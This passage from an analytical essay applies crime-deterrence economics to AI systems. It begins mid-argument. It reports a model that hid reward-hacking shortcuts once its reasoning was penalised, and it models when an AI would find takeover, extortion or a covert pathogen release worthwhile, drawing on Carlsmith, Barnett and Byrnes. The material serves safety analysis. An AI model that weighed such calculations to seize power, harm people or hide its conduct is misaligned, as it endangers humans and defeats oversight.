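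Self-reports have their own bias, since people who are good at hiding crimes from the police may also hide them from an interviewer. Still, in the US youth survey, the lowest-scoring quarter of 17-year-old men reported nearly three times as much crime as the highest-scoring quarter, and that figure doesn't depend on arrests. High scorers would have to lie a great deal to account for the whole gap.

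So abler people probably do commit less street crime, though the difference is smaller than it first appeared. No comparable test exists for embezzlement or fraud, where the victim may never learn of the loss. The bias is probably largest for these offences, which are also the ones where ability raises the illicit return the most.

### A race between hiding and detection

All of these studies compare people facing the same police at about the same time. They don't show that p falls when everybody becomes more capable, because the enforcers may improve too.

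In an earlier example, an agent's chance of punishment was 0.3/c, so its growing capability eventually made harm the better bet. That formula assumed that the enforcer stood still. If e is the enforcer's capability, starting at 1, and p depends on the ratio between them, then p = 0.3e/c. With the same returns and sanction as before, the margin becomes

M = 10c − 14c + (0.3e/c)(40c) = 12e − 4c

The agent does better by showing restraint as long as the enforcer is more than a third as capable as the agent. If both become ten times as capable, p stays at 30% and the margin is ten times as large. In this example, whether restraint is better depends on the enforcer's capability relative to the agent's, which an observer who tracked only the agent would miss.

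Enforcers don't improve automatically. Stigler points out that a society could hire enough police to identify almost every speeding car, but chooses not to because of the cost. In Baha's model, enforcers also have to notice that they have fallen behind. An attacker can pay to develop a way of hiding, and a defender can pay to develop a way of detecting attacks. Attacks are detectable only if the defender was the last to invest. The attacker knows who is ahead, but the defender knows only whether she has caught anything lately. If she has caught nothing for a month, she may have been lucky, or her detection may no longer work. The longer she catches nothing, the more she suspects that her detection has stopped working, until she pays for an upgrade.

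If hiding is expensive compared with what it gains, neither the attacker nor the defender invests, and attacks remain detectable. Heavier fines can make hiding worth paying for. Suppose an attacker makes $300 a month after expected fines while detectable and $1,000 while hidden, and a new way of hiding would last ten months. The method is worth $7,000, so the attacker won't pay $8,000 for it. If heavier fines reduce the detectable profit to zero, the method is worth $10,000, and the attacker buys it. Baha finds that, for this reason, raising penalties above a certain level can increase average harm. If the attacker became capable enough to develop the same method for $6,000, they would start an arms race with the defender even if fines stayed the same.

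In Baha's model, the chance of detection and the size of the fine also have different effects, even when the expected fine is the same. A 10% monthly chance of an $8,000 fine and a 20% chance of a $4,000 fine are equivalent to a risk-neutral offender, but the higher detection rate gives the defender more information. If she starts with even odds that her detection works, and attacks continue throughout, six months without a detection should lower her confidence to 35% at the 10% rate and 21% at the 20% rate. At the higher rate, she therefore discovers sooner that she is behind, so hiding is less valuable and the attacker invests less in it.

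For AI systems, much of the chance of being caught currently comes from the reasoning that many models write before answering. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's reasoning during training. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

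Someone who monitored only the open discussion would have thought the penalty was working, like the police chief who counts convictions. But the model only partly resembles Malik's offenders. They foresee a punishment and decide how much to spend on avoiding it, whereas training can make a habit more or less common without the model planning anything. Google's figures don't show that this model meant to hide what it did. For the people overseeing it, the effect on p is the same whether or not it meant to, and Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

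## How capability changes what punishment costs

A lower chance of punishment weakens deterrence less if capable agents also have more to lose. Convicted offenders can lose the gains from the offence, money in fines, time, and the lawful income that a criminal record prevents them from earning. Only some of these losses grow with capability.

In *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011) define the sanction for theft as the value of the stolen goods plus a further penalty. A tax evader in their model pays the tax she owed plus a penalty proportional to it, so her sanction grows with the amount she evades. Becker compared prison to queueing. Both take time, so they cost the most to people whose time is worth the most.

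Suppose two people commit fraud. One could earn $30,000 a year lawfully and steals $20,000. The other, who is more capable, could earn $300,000 a year lawfully and steals $200,000. Each has to return the stolen money, pay a $10,000 fine and spend a year in prison, and each then earns 20% less for ten years because of the conviction.

| What conviction costs | Lower earner | Higher earner |
|---|---|---|
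| Confiscated haul | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Fixed fine | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Pay lost in prison | $30,000 | $300,000 |
| Pay lost afterwards | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Total | $120,000 | $1,110,000 |

The fine equals four months' lawful pay for the lower-paid offender and 12 days' for the higher-paid one. A court that replaced prison with a fixed fine would therefore weaken deterrence most for the person with the most earning power. The losses in the last row are the least certain. A surgeon may lose her licence and never practise again, while a programmer who sells software through a company may have customers who never ask about her past.

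Confiscation keeps pace with the haul automatically, but it can't deter theft by itself. If the chance of punishment is 10%, a thief who takes $200,000 still keeps $180,000 on average. With K for everything in the sanction except the confiscated gain, the restraint margin becomes

M = L − (1 − p)G + pK

### A larger lawful stake

Better lawful prospects can deter crime by raising both the legitimate returns a person would give up (L) and the expected sanction (S). Suppose a chemist earning $60,000 a year could take an unpaid month off to make illegal drugs. She would give up $5,000 in pay, which counts toward L. She would also face a 10% chance of a year in prison followed by ten years at 20% lower pay. That outcome would cost her $180,000 in earnings, so the risk of it adds $18,000 to S.

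If her lawful pay doubles and the return from the drugs doesn't change, L and S both double. The margin rises by $23,000, $5,000 from L and $18,000 from S. Lochner's rule includes the same two effects, as the lawful wage and the future earnings that prison would take away.

Either effect can disappear. If she can make the drugs in the evenings, only the $18,000 remains. If whatever doubled her pay also halved her chance of punishment, her margin rises by only $5,000.

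### When there is nothing more to take

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and firms that can't pay for the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one. The model concerns accidents, but people's assets also limit what they can be made to pay for deliberate offences.

Suppose precautions that take $5,000 worth of effort would cut the chance of a $100,000 accident from 20% to 10%. They are worth taking because they prevent $10,000 of expected harm. Someone who has $100,000 and must pay for any accident will take them. Someone with $30,000 can't lose more than that, so the precautions save her only $3,000 and she won't take them. She also has little reason to buy full insurance, because 70% of the premium would cover losses she would never have to pay.

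Shavell found that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a careful person owes nothing even if an accident happens. The precautions then save the person with $30,000 her entire expected liability of $6,000, so she takes them. If she had only $20,000 to lose, she would not take them.

Greater ability usually brings more wealth, which raises the maximum an agent can be made to pay, but the harm the agent can do may grow faster. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Able agents can also deliberately reduce the amount that can be collected from them, for instance by paying out a risky company's cash to its shareholders before anything goes wrong.

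Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who can't pay from injurers who can't be found, which earlier writers had treated as one problem. Better investigation raises p, but it can't make someone who owns $30,000 pay $100,000.

A ceiling also affects which offence an agent chooses. Stigler observed that a thief who will lose his hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. He called the missing incentive marginal deterrence, the extra penalty an offender faces for doing something worse.

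Suppose a bookkeeper can steal $20,000 from a client, or $25,000 in a way that bankrupts the client. She faces a 10% chance of punishment for either theft, and the court would take back the money and impose the maximum further penalty of $100,000. The smaller theft is worth $8,000 to her on average and the larger one $12,500, so she bankrupts the client to steal an extra $5,000. If the court cut the penalty for the smaller theft to $40,000, that theft would be worth $14,000 and she would choose it instead. But the smaller theft would also compare better with honest work, so more people might commit it.

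### Gains that outgrow the penalty

Stigler also showed that if the chance of punishment and the penalty stay fixed, a larger haul is always better for the offender. It follows that no finite penalty can deter an agent whose illicit return keeps growing while the other terms stand still. From the formula with K, restraint is the better bet only while

G < (L + pK) / (1 − p)

Suppose L is $40,000, p is 20% and K is $1 million. The limit is then $300,000. An agent whose illicit return starts at $10,000 and doubles with each step in capability passes the limit at the fifth step, when its return reaches $320,000. Raising K to $2 million moves the limit to $550,000, which the agent passes one step later. Even a $10 million penalty delays the agent by only three steps compared with the original penalty.

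Raising p does much more. If K stays at $1 million and p rises to 95%, the limit is $19.8 million and the agent doesn't pass it until the eleventh step. The limit is this high because confiscation takes back 95% of the haul on average, however large it is. If a court can't find and recover the haul, the limit at 95% is only $990,000, and the agent passes it at the seventh step.

### Rare but severe penalties

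Taken to its extreme, Becker's case for catching fewer people and fining them more implies pushing the probability of punishment towards zero and raising the penalty to match. This minimises society's loss if offenders respond only to the product of the two. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm summed up the policy as hanging offenders with probability zero.

Becker thought savings on police and courts explained why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts harshly but caught few offenders. He did not recommend this policy for every case. If offenders like risk, a moderate probability of punishment and a moderate penalty are best in his model. He also suggested that juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is extreme.

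The evidence he cited came from Smigel and Ehrlich, who compared US states' figures for seven serious crimes. Crime was lower where conviction was more likely and where punishment was harsher, but probability usually had the larger effect. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the probability of conviction is convictions divided by offences. A state that records more of its crimes will therefore appear to have both more crime and a lower probability of conviction, even if conviction deters nobody. But the later research that Chalfin and McCrary reviewed supports the same conclusion, with much better evidence that policing deters crime than that harsher punishment does.

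Dhami and al-Nowaihi tested whether Becker's argument depends on his assumption about how people weigh probabilities. They replaced expected utility with two theories that fit experiments better, and the argument still held. They think the real obstacles include offenders who go bankrupt, wrongful convictions, public ideas of fairness, officials who collude with offenders to avoid a huge fine, and people whom no penalty deters.

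Wrongful convictions are unjust, and they also weaken deterrence, as Stigler pointed out. If p is the chance that an offender is punished, q is the chance that an honest agent is punished, and S is the penalty, offending adds only (p − q)S to the agent's expected loss. With a penalty of $8,000, p at 10% and q at 0.5%, offending adds $760. If the government cuts p to 1%, raises the penalty to $80,000 and leaves q unchanged, the guilty still expect to lose $800. But the honest now expect to lose $400 instead of $40, so offending adds only $400.

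A severe penalty for minor offences also leaves little room to punish worse offences more harshly, and it gives offenders more reason to hide. Severe penalties are a poor substitute for detection when agents are capable, since they may already be hard to catch.

### What an AI system can lose

Salib and Goldstein, who want AI systems to have contract and property rights, argue that under present law, threats would do little to deter a highly capable AI system whose goals conflict with its developer's. The developer already has every reason to shut it down or retrain it, so the system expects this whether or not it offends. In the notation above, q is close to p. The argument is strongest for a system that expects its developer to discover its goals, because one that expects to hide them and keep running has something to lose by drawing attention to itself.

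Salib and Goldstein add that if AI systems could own property, courts could match the size of a penalty to the seriousness of the offence. They propose basing some penalties on how far a violation helped the system towards power that humans could not control, because such a violation may do no harm at first. These penalties might look severe, but Salib and Goldstein expect unusually competent systems to find the rules easier to follow.

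Taking money deters a system only if it wants something that money will buy later. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, compare an AI agent's account to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an owner let a slave trade with and that capped the owner's liability. An AI agent could likewise be required to hold capital or insurance before it does business. When nobody can identify an agent's owner, they suggest following maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused.

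Requiring an agent to post a bond before it starts work ensures there is money to confiscate if it steals. Shavell (2005) examined minimum asset and insurance requirements for people who might otherwise be unable to pay. If an agent could earn $1,000 honestly or steal $20,000 that nobody can recover, and the chance of punishment is 50%, the bond must exceed $38,000 to deter theft. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing economies of AI agents, uses the chance of detection, the size of the stake and the share confiscated to calculate how much theft it can deter. Its prototype settings deter about ten cents' worth, and realistic settings require stakes so large that only agents with cheap capital could afford high-risk work.

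A bond's effect also depends on who posts it. If the operator does, the operator has a reason to supervise the system, but the system has no reason to avoid forfeiting the bond unless it values the operator's money.

Future business is the AI counterpart of the prospects that a criminal record closes off. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, modelled an agent that customers trust with more money as its reputation improves. A good reputation raises both the future fees it would lose and the amount it could steal now. When reputation changes slowly and the agent has posted no bond, a better reputation makes theft more tempting if

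θ(1 − β) > f

where θ is the share of the entrusted money it can steal, f is its fee, and β is how much it values the next period's income relative to this one's.

In their numerical work, the agent can steal 70% and earns a 6% fee. If it values each period's income at 95% of the previous one's, every $1,000 of business it gets each period is worth $1,200 in total fees, against $700 from theft, so a better reputation makes the agent safer to deal with. At 90%, the fees are worth $600, less than the theft, so a better reputation makes the agent more dangerous. An agent that can easily return under a new name loses less by cheating, since it gives up only the difference between its old reputation and a beginner's. Gatta and colleagues found that forcing a cheat to start again generally deterred cheating more than letting it keep its name and part of its reputation.

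Computing power is useful for many aims, so its loss might deter systems that have no interest in money. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents deposit processor time and forfeit it if they break a contract. Losing the deposit affects only a system that needs the processor time after the offence and can't easily rent more elsewhere. A more capable system may well be able to rent more.

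Withdrawing permissions can be a more precise punishment. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes disabling an agent's tools, shared memory or communication channels, or excluding it temporarily or permanently from valuable transactions. Losing these permissions punishes an agent only if it wants the work they allow or needs them for some other aim, and not if it would use them only for its owner's purposes.

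Permanent shutdown can deter a system even if the system doesn't fear it. A system that wants to cure patients would lose all the cures it would have achieved later. But it would lose little if its replacement would cure just as many, and a system that cares only about its current task would lose nothing once the task is done.

Copies weaken all of these penalties. If 1,000 copies share an aim and an offence by one of them benefits all, shutting down the offender removes at most a thousandth of the group's operation. Leibo and colleagues compare an agent that copies itself and obtains new credentials to a "phoenix company", which closes to escape its debts and reopens under another name. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could similarly evade a sanction on a model by changing 1% of its parameters and releasing it as a new version.

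Registration could make this harder, especially if the few companies that supply the underlying models refuse service to unregistered or banned agents. Requiring a bond for every new identity would also make copying expensive. Penalizing every copy would restore the size of the loss from punishment, but it would also punish copies that had done nothing wrong, and a copy that expects to be punished for what the others do has less reason to behave well.

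Copies that run for only a few minutes may have little to lose from later penalties, just as they may have little to gain from later payments. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a 2026 proposal for governing agents, considers social disapproval as a further sanction. It treats the effect of disapproval on an agent's conduct as unknown, and notes that the effect may differ for agents created for a single task.

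Penalties during training work differently because they directly lower the score an algorithm is learning to maximize, so the algorithm doesn't need to have money or fear shutdown. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without any agreement. This behaviour fell sharply when the researchers penalized prices above the market average, and it almost vanished under large penalties. But the simulation applied the penalty automatically whenever a price was too high, so it offers little guidance about misconduct that is hard to detect.

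Some sanctions are useful even against an agent that nothing deters. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a set of rules for AI agents that maintain a shared body of knowledge, assumes that some of them will keep no memory from one task to the next. It limits how fast a misbehaving agent can act, then suspends its privileges and eventually bans it. A limit of ten edits an hour slows the damage even if it doesn't deter the agent. In that case, the sanction lowers G, the return from further harm, but adds nothing to S.

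## When the prize is control over everyone else

Sanctions require someone with the power to impose them. A thief who gets away with the money may still be arrested and convicted years later. But a general who seizes the government decides whom the courts prosecute, so nearly all his risk is that the attempt fails.

An attempt to seize control succeeds with some probability q. If success removes the punisher and failure always brings punishment, the chance of punishment is 1 − q. Anything that raises the chance of success therefore lowers the chance of punishment by the same amount. Embezzlement is different, because taking the money and avoiding arrest afterwards require different skills.

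### Satisfaction, ambition, inhibition and failure aversion

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks when an AI system would have good reason to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in harmful ways that its developers did not intend. According to the common instrumental convergence argument, power helps with a wide range of goals, so systems with very different goals would all seek it. Carlsmith thinks people often stop at this argument without considering that a system with some reason to seek power can have a better reason not to. He concedes that his own 2021 report partly neglected this.

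Incentives matter only if a system makes plans, carries them out consistently and considers plans that involve going rogue. It also has to care about outcomes far enough ahead to win power and then use it. A system that only wants to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes may have no time to benefit from hacking into extra computers. Carlsmith expects ordinary commercial development to produce systems that meet these conditions or come close, because a good automated employee needs most of the same abilities. He is less sure that the incentives will favour going rogue.

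To compare them, he sets the system's best rogue option against its best non-rogue option, and separates four attitudes:

- Satisfaction is how good the best non-rogue option is from the system's point of view.
- Ambition is how much it values the power it would have after succeeding.
- Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way.
- Failure aversion is how much it dislikes trying and failing.

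Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She puts her chance of success at about 50%. Her satisfaction depends on how much she likes her job and salary. If she succeeds, she will have to move abroad under a false name, so her ambition is how much she wants $10 million in those circumstances. She would also have to lie and steal, which may put her off. If she fails, the attempt could go unnoticed or she could be arrested.

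Carlsmith gives no values for these attitudes, so the ones here are invented. Keeping her job is worth $2 million to her, and $10 million on the run is worth the same as $5 million at home. Half of her failures would leave her in her job, and half would end in an arrest that she values at −$3 million, so failure is worth −$0.5 million on average. The attempt is then worth $2.25 million, which is $250,000 more than the job. If she would give up more than $250,000 to avoid lying and stealing, she stays honest.

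An employer could change her decision by paying her more, securing the payment system or hiring people with stronger scruples. Carlsmith calls shaping an AI system's options "option control" and shaping what it wants "motivation control". In his view, writers on AI safety focus too much on the extremes, such as a system people could trust with any amount of power, or security that would hold against any motives. Societies prevent crime with moderate amounts of both, by making crime hard to get away with and teaching children that it is wrong.

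### The success threshold

Let T be the value to the agent of a successful seizure of control and F the value of a failed one. As before, L is the value of its best lawful alternative. For a risk-neutral agent, the attempt is the better bet when

qT + (1 − q)F > L

Subtracting F from both sides gives q(T − F) > L − F, so the agent does better to attempt when q is above the success threshold

q* = (L − F) / (T − F)

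If T is 100, F is 0 and L is 60, the threshold is 0.6. An agent with a 50% chance of success does better to stay within the law, with a restraint margin of +10. If growth in capability raises L to 90, the threshold rises to 0.9, which by itself favors restraint. But if the same growth raises the agent's chance of success to 95%, the attempt is worth 95, more than the lawful 90, and the restraint margin falls to −5.

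Some costs fall on the agent whether it wins or loses, such as the factories that a war destroys. Writing k for these costs,

q* = (L + k − F) / (T − F)

A cost of 10 reduces the value of the attempt from 95 to 85, so the agent with a lawful return of 90 now does better by showing restraint. Its threshold is exactly 1, so even a guaranteed victory would only match the lawful outcome. Inhibition can work the same way, because the employee has to lie whether or not she gets the money.

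Making failure worse also raises the threshold, but it works poorly against a strong agent. With L at 60, deterring an attempt with a 95% chance of success would require F to be below −700. At 99%, F would have to be below −3,900, and at 99.9%, below −39,900. No penalty for failure can deter an agent that is certain to succeed, but a loss of more than 40 whether it succeeded or failed would.

The threshold also shows why a risk-neutral AI system is hard to buy off. Forethought points out that a system with a 50% chance of taking over the universe might not believe an offer of more than half of it, and that if it did receive that much, it might soon be able to seize the rest.

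Even mild risk aversion greatly lowers the payment a system would accept to give up a chance at control. Forethought describes a system that is nearly indifferent between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001, so it is close to risk-neutral about sums of that size. It would give up a 50% chance of the universe for what it believed was a 51% chance of about $3.94 million. Spread over time, that is about $1,000 a day.

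But larger offers soon stop helping, because the value of any payment to such a system has a ceiling. If the system thinks there is a 90% chance that humans will keep their promise and values a failed takeover at zero, no offer can deter it from a takeover that is more than 90% likely to succeed. Above that point, only greater trust in the promise would help.

### Barnett's argument for lawful wealth

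In a comment on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), an earlier version of the same analysis, Matthew Barnett argued that even a feasible takeover may be a poor choice.

He argues that an AI system that cared only about paperclips could sell its labour, grow rich and buy an enormous number of them, so a violent takeover has to beat that outcome and not merely poverty or shutdown. War also wastes resources and gives everyone whose plans the conqueror threatens, including other AI systems, a reason to fight back. It is risky too, because somebody might uncover the plot while the attacker is recruiting allies, or the attacker might lose. Finally, he doubts that one AI will control everything or that all AI systems will unite against all humans. He thinks any future wars of conquest are more likely to be between mixed coalitions of humans and AIs.

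None of this requires AI systems to be weak or kind. In the threshold formula, lawful wealth raises L, the waste of war raises k, penalties for losing reduce F, and resistance from other AI systems reduces q.

History offers some support. *Fireside Friday* (2023), a post on the military-history blog A Collection of Unmitigated Pedantry, argues that industrialization made war far more destructive while greatly raising the return on factories and infrastructure, so a state that wanted its neighbour's resources did better to build more factories and buy the resources. It adds that nuclear weapons then made the losses from total war effectively infinite. This argument fits rivals that can badly hurt each other. But industrial states also conquered most of Africa in the late nineteenth century, when their weapons gave them a large advantage over the people who lived there.

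Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disputed the premise about lawful wealth in an exchange under Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). He argued that a paperclip-maximizing AI could produce some paperclips without property rights and many more with them, but might produce still more if it could also start pandemics, which don't make AIs ill. Property rights therefore don't remove the temptation to break the remaining rules.

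However rich the AI becomes, its lawful wealth excludes what other people own. If everything in the world is worth 100 and others own 40 of it, the AI has 60. It can try to buy the rest, but it has to give the sellers something in exchange. Trade may make the whole world richer, but that would also increase what a conqueror could take.

In Byrnes's example, an AI could expect to double its net worth if the humans it does business with fell ill and died, and it has a 40% chance of being found out if it secretly releases a pathogen. If discovery would cost it everything and its present wealth is 1, it ends up with 2 if it releases the pathogen undetected (T), 0 if it is found out (F) and 1 if it does not release it (L). Releasing the pathogen is the better bet when the chance of escaping discovery is above a threshold of 50%, and here that chance is 60%.

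Barnett replied that this would be a bad plan in the near future, because a pandemic would cause a recession, humans would still control most of the physical world, and the survivors would retaliate. He accepts that harming humans may become easier later, when they matter less to the economy, but argues that AIs would also have less reason to do it. He compares humans in that future to hunter-gatherers today, who almost never obstruct anyone's plans because they control no major government, so there is little point in attacking them.

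### When conflict gets cheaper

As humans own a smaller share of the world, seizing their property brings in less, but they also have less to defend it with. Whether conquest becomes more attractive depends on whether the gains from seizure fall faster than humans' ability to resist it.

In a simple model, a fall in the share of the world that humans own can make seizing it either more or less worthwhile for a group of AI systems. The world is worth 100, and the group is certain to win if it tries to seize everything humans own. Human resistance destroys resources worth 200 times the square of the human share, so halving that share cuts the damage to a quarter. Seizing the property also costs the group a fixed 3, because other AI systems become less willing to trade with it.

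| Share that humans own | Gain from seizing it | Cost of conflict | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 75 | −15 |
| 20% | 20 | 11 | +9 |
| 2% | 2 | 3.1 | −1.1 |

Conquest is profitable only while humans own between about 3% and 47% of the world, because they can do too much damage if they own more and have too little to take if they own less. The lower limit exists only because of the fixed cost of 3. Without that cost, seizing the last 2% would cost less than 0.1 and bring in 2. Barnett's point about hunter-gatherers therefore depends on someone other than the victims making theft expensive.

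He gives reasons to expect this. Today's AI systems will themselves become obsolete, so they may want a norm that protects less capable agents, much as people who expect to grow old have a reason to protect the elderly. Humans can also negotiate and keep agreements, unlike the wild animals that people kill incidentally when they clear a forest. And humans may be able to enhance their own abilities. Byrnes doubts the first reason. He argues that a norm protects nobody unless agents care about it for its own sake or someone powerful enough enforces it, and that the enforcers may decide they would gain by changing sides.

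Barnett's claim that rational parties would rather compromise than fight comes from James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that such parties go to war because bargaining fails, not just because their values differ. Fighting destroys things, so there is normally some way to divide what is in dispute that both sides prefer to war.

Such a division may still leave the weaker side with very little. If humans and AIs each have an even chance of winning a world worth 100, and fighting would cost each side 10, each expects 40 from war. Humans could then keep up to 60 in a peaceful settlement. If the AIs' chance of winning rises to 95% and their cost of fighting falls to 2, they expect 93 from war, and the most that humans could keep is 7. In general, the limit is

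100(1 − q) + k

where q is the AIs' chance of winning and k is what the fighting would cost them. It falls towards zero as victory becomes more certain and war gets cheaper. The bargain can keep the peace throughout and still take almost everything that humans own.

Byrnes calls this kind of bargain extortion. An AI could demand money for not releasing a pathogen, then demand more five minutes later. It might also do better to release the pathogen secretly, since a public threat would expose the AI. He expects AI systems to lose less and less by going to war, while humans have less and less to offer for peace, until the best deal humans can get is a painless death.

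Barnett agrees that extortion could happen, but he thinks AI systems would create so much wealth that humans would still end up better off than if nobody had built them. He says he has not fully defended this view. Growth can make up for a smaller share of the economy as long as that share doesn't fall to zero. For example, 7% of an economy a hundred times the size of today's would be seven times today's entire economy.

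### What the human record shows

Barnett also argues that if powerful agents with different values had a strong incentive to seize control from one another, as the usual argument for expecting takeover holds, people should already be doing it constantly. He points out that his own values differ at least partly from those of almost everyone else, yet nobody has violently disempowered him.

Byrnes attributes this mostly to human psychology. He estimates that about 99% of people are strongly motivated to do what the people they respect would approve of. Institutions can rely on them to staff the police, the courts and the tax office. If almost everyone were like the other 1%, people would have to ask what stopped each official from using his position for personal gain.

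Barnett answers that people avoid fraud mainly because societies have made sure it seldom works. When cheating works, it spreads, as it has among students who use ChatGPT to do their schoolwork. This may well be right, but it weakens his case. If people are honest because dishonesty fails, AI systems would have the same reason to be honest only while human institutions could make their dishonesty fail.

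Erich Grunewald, another commenter on Carlsmith's earlier essay, pointed out that Neanderthals could fight back, that violence harmed modern humans too, and that no single human controlled all the others. The Neanderthals died out anyway, and Grunewald thinks this was largely because of what humans did. Barnett conceded that a less intelligent population sometimes disappears when it lives alongside a more intelligent one, though he doubts that Neanderthals were much less intelligent. He disputes the stronger claim that a more intelligent population will by default find it useful to wipe out any other whose values differ. The Neanderthal case shows that a population can vanish without anybody planning a takeover, but it is weak evidence for the stronger claim, because it is one example and nobody knows how much deliberate violence contributed.

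AI systems could also end up in control peacefully. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt observed that people who worry about losing control by lawful means will find little comfort in Barnett's argument. AI systems that had legally acquired most of the world might decide that humans used too many resources, and reduce humans' rights and numbers through proper procedures until a small population lived in something like a nature reserve. Barnett considers a lawful transfer of wealth much better than a violent one and not very bad in itself. Part of their disagreement is about what would count as a catastrophe, which estimates of incentives can't settle.

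### Decisive strategic advantage

Most of Barnett's argument concerns takeovers that might fail or would use up a lot of resources. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more extreme case, a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a level of technological and other advantages that would let an agent achieve complete world domination.

Carlsmith argues that much of the classic writing on AI risk assumes this situation, and that the assumption makes the incentives look simpler than they otherwise would. He considers a slightly stronger condition than Bostrom's, in which a superintelligent system, one vastly better than humans at all cognitive tasks, could take over extremely easily and in many ways. Its aversion to failure then has little effect on its decision, because it will almost certainly succeed. In the formula, F drops out as q approaches 1.

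Having more available routes weakens inhibition. A system that refuses to lie can look for a takeover plan that involves no lies, or none that meet its own definition of a lie. Suppose the system's dislike of each route, measured in the same units as T, is independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 50. The expected dislike of the least objectionable route is then 25 with one route, 5 with nine routes and 0.5 with 99.

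Ease and variety are separate conditions, although Carlsmith expects them to go together. The risk of failure would do little to deter a system with a single, nearly certain route to power, but its inhibitions could still stop it. If the system instead had a thousand routes, each with a 10% chance of success, and could try only one, it would have to take failure seriously, but it could probably find a route that its inhibitions didn't rule out.

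When both conditions hold and the takeover itself destroys little, the agent only has to compare T with L. Even a lawful return of 99 is then too small to deter a takeover if control is worth 100. Bostrom gives the example of a system whose only task is to make one paperclip. It has no use for most of the world, but it might take over anyway to be slightly more certain that it had made the paperclip.

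Carlsmith separates easy power-seeking, which is very likely to succeed, from non-easy power-seeking, which has a real but uncertain chance. Saying that an AI "can" take over could mean either. He notes that you might be able to rob your local drugstore and get away with it, but the difficulty still affects your incentives. If a successful takeover is worth 100 (T) and a failed one is worth 0 (F), a system with a 10% chance of taking over does better to accept any lawful return above 10, while a system with a 99% chance would need a return above 99.

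### Preferences that would still favour restraint

An agent with a decisive advantage still does better by staying lawful if it doesn't want what a takeover would bring. It might value a world that humans govern, or dislike ruling. A takeover might also be worth less to it than it first appears, for example because the fighting would destroy what the agent hoped to use. In each case T is no greater than L, so a higher chance of success gives the agent no reason to attempt a takeover.

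Inhibitions can still work if they cover the result as well as particular methods. A rule against taking over the world applies to every route, including those that a rule against hacking would leave open. Carlsmith suggests that developers with good control over a system's inhibitions could block most routes by adding inhibitions against manipulation and against anything humans would object to at the time. The hard part is getting a very capable system to apply such rules as its developers meant them.

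Modest goals also help restrain a system, but they may not be enough alone. A system that can get 99.9% of what it wants lawfully gains only 0.1% from taking over, so a slight dislike of taking over would hold it back. Without that dislike, even so small a gain would be reason enough to take over, as it is for the system with one paperclip to make. A system that cares only about the next few minutes has a stronger reason to hold back if taking over would take longer than that.

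Extra risk aversion does much less. Forethought's more cautious system, which would settle for $394, would get 99.995% of its maximum possible utility from $1,000. It would prefer a guaranteed $1,000 to a 99.99% chance of taking over. But if it thought there was even a 0.1% chance that humans would break their promise, it would do better to attempt the takeover. Forethought accepts that deals of this kind probably cannot stop a system from attempting a takeover when it is almost certain to succeed.

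Carlsmith concludes in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that it is hard to influence an AI that is too dominant by rewarding it for cooperation. He is more hopeful about AIs whose motives people can satisfy soon or with limited resources. The hardest case is an AI that wants as much as possible for as long as possible, since it would always gain by taking what humans had kept for themselves.

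An AI that cared slightly about humans might spare their lives but still take over. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that an AI would probably lose well under a billionth of its eventual resources by delaying its industrial expansion long enough to spare the people in its way. A system that valued human survival at a millionth of those resources would therefore accept the delay, but it would not give up a takeover that brought it an extra 10%. This weak motive would also be much less likely to prevent deaths from other causes, such as fighting during the takeover.

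### Would one AI gain such an advantage?

The case for expecting a single dominant system rests mainly on speed. If AI systems help build better AI systems, progress may accelerate, and a small lead may turn into a very large one. With ordinary exponential growth, an actor that starts 10% ahead of its rival stays 10% ahead. But if each actor's growth rate always equals its current size, two actors that start at 1.1 and 1 reach about 2.4 and 2 after half a unit of time. After 0.9 units they reach 110 and 10, so the leader is eleven times as large as its rival.

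This kind of reasoning appears in the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*. One view is that an actor that began with more than half of the world's resources and refused to trade would control a growing fraction of world output. Earth may have enough room for growth to give that actor a decisive advantage before anyone settles space. The opposing view is that sending power and data between planets is difficult and radiation constantly damages equipment, and that neither suggests one actor would dominate permanently.

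Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent system would have a decisive advantage if AI capabilities increased extremely fast. He guesses that even a barely superintelligent system could break through the best security of early 2025. But by the time such a system arrives, slightly weaker AI systems will already have strengthened computer security and may be monitoring the new one, and rival developers' systems will be improving quickly too. It is also unclear how far one superintelligence would outmatch large numbers of fast copies of a system only somewhat better than humans. He doesn't trust the simple growth model either, because it leaves out obstacles that real projects meet. To keep growing, for instance, the leading system might have to train new systems that differ from it in important ways, and a takeover might then depend on several AIs coordinating.

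These are good reasons to doubt that one system would quickly overpower all the others, but weaker reasons to expect humans to stay in control, because most of them depend on other powerful AI systems remaining on the humans' side. Carlsmith thinks it may well be possible to avoid a single dominant AI, but much harder to avoid a situation in which several AIs could take control together.

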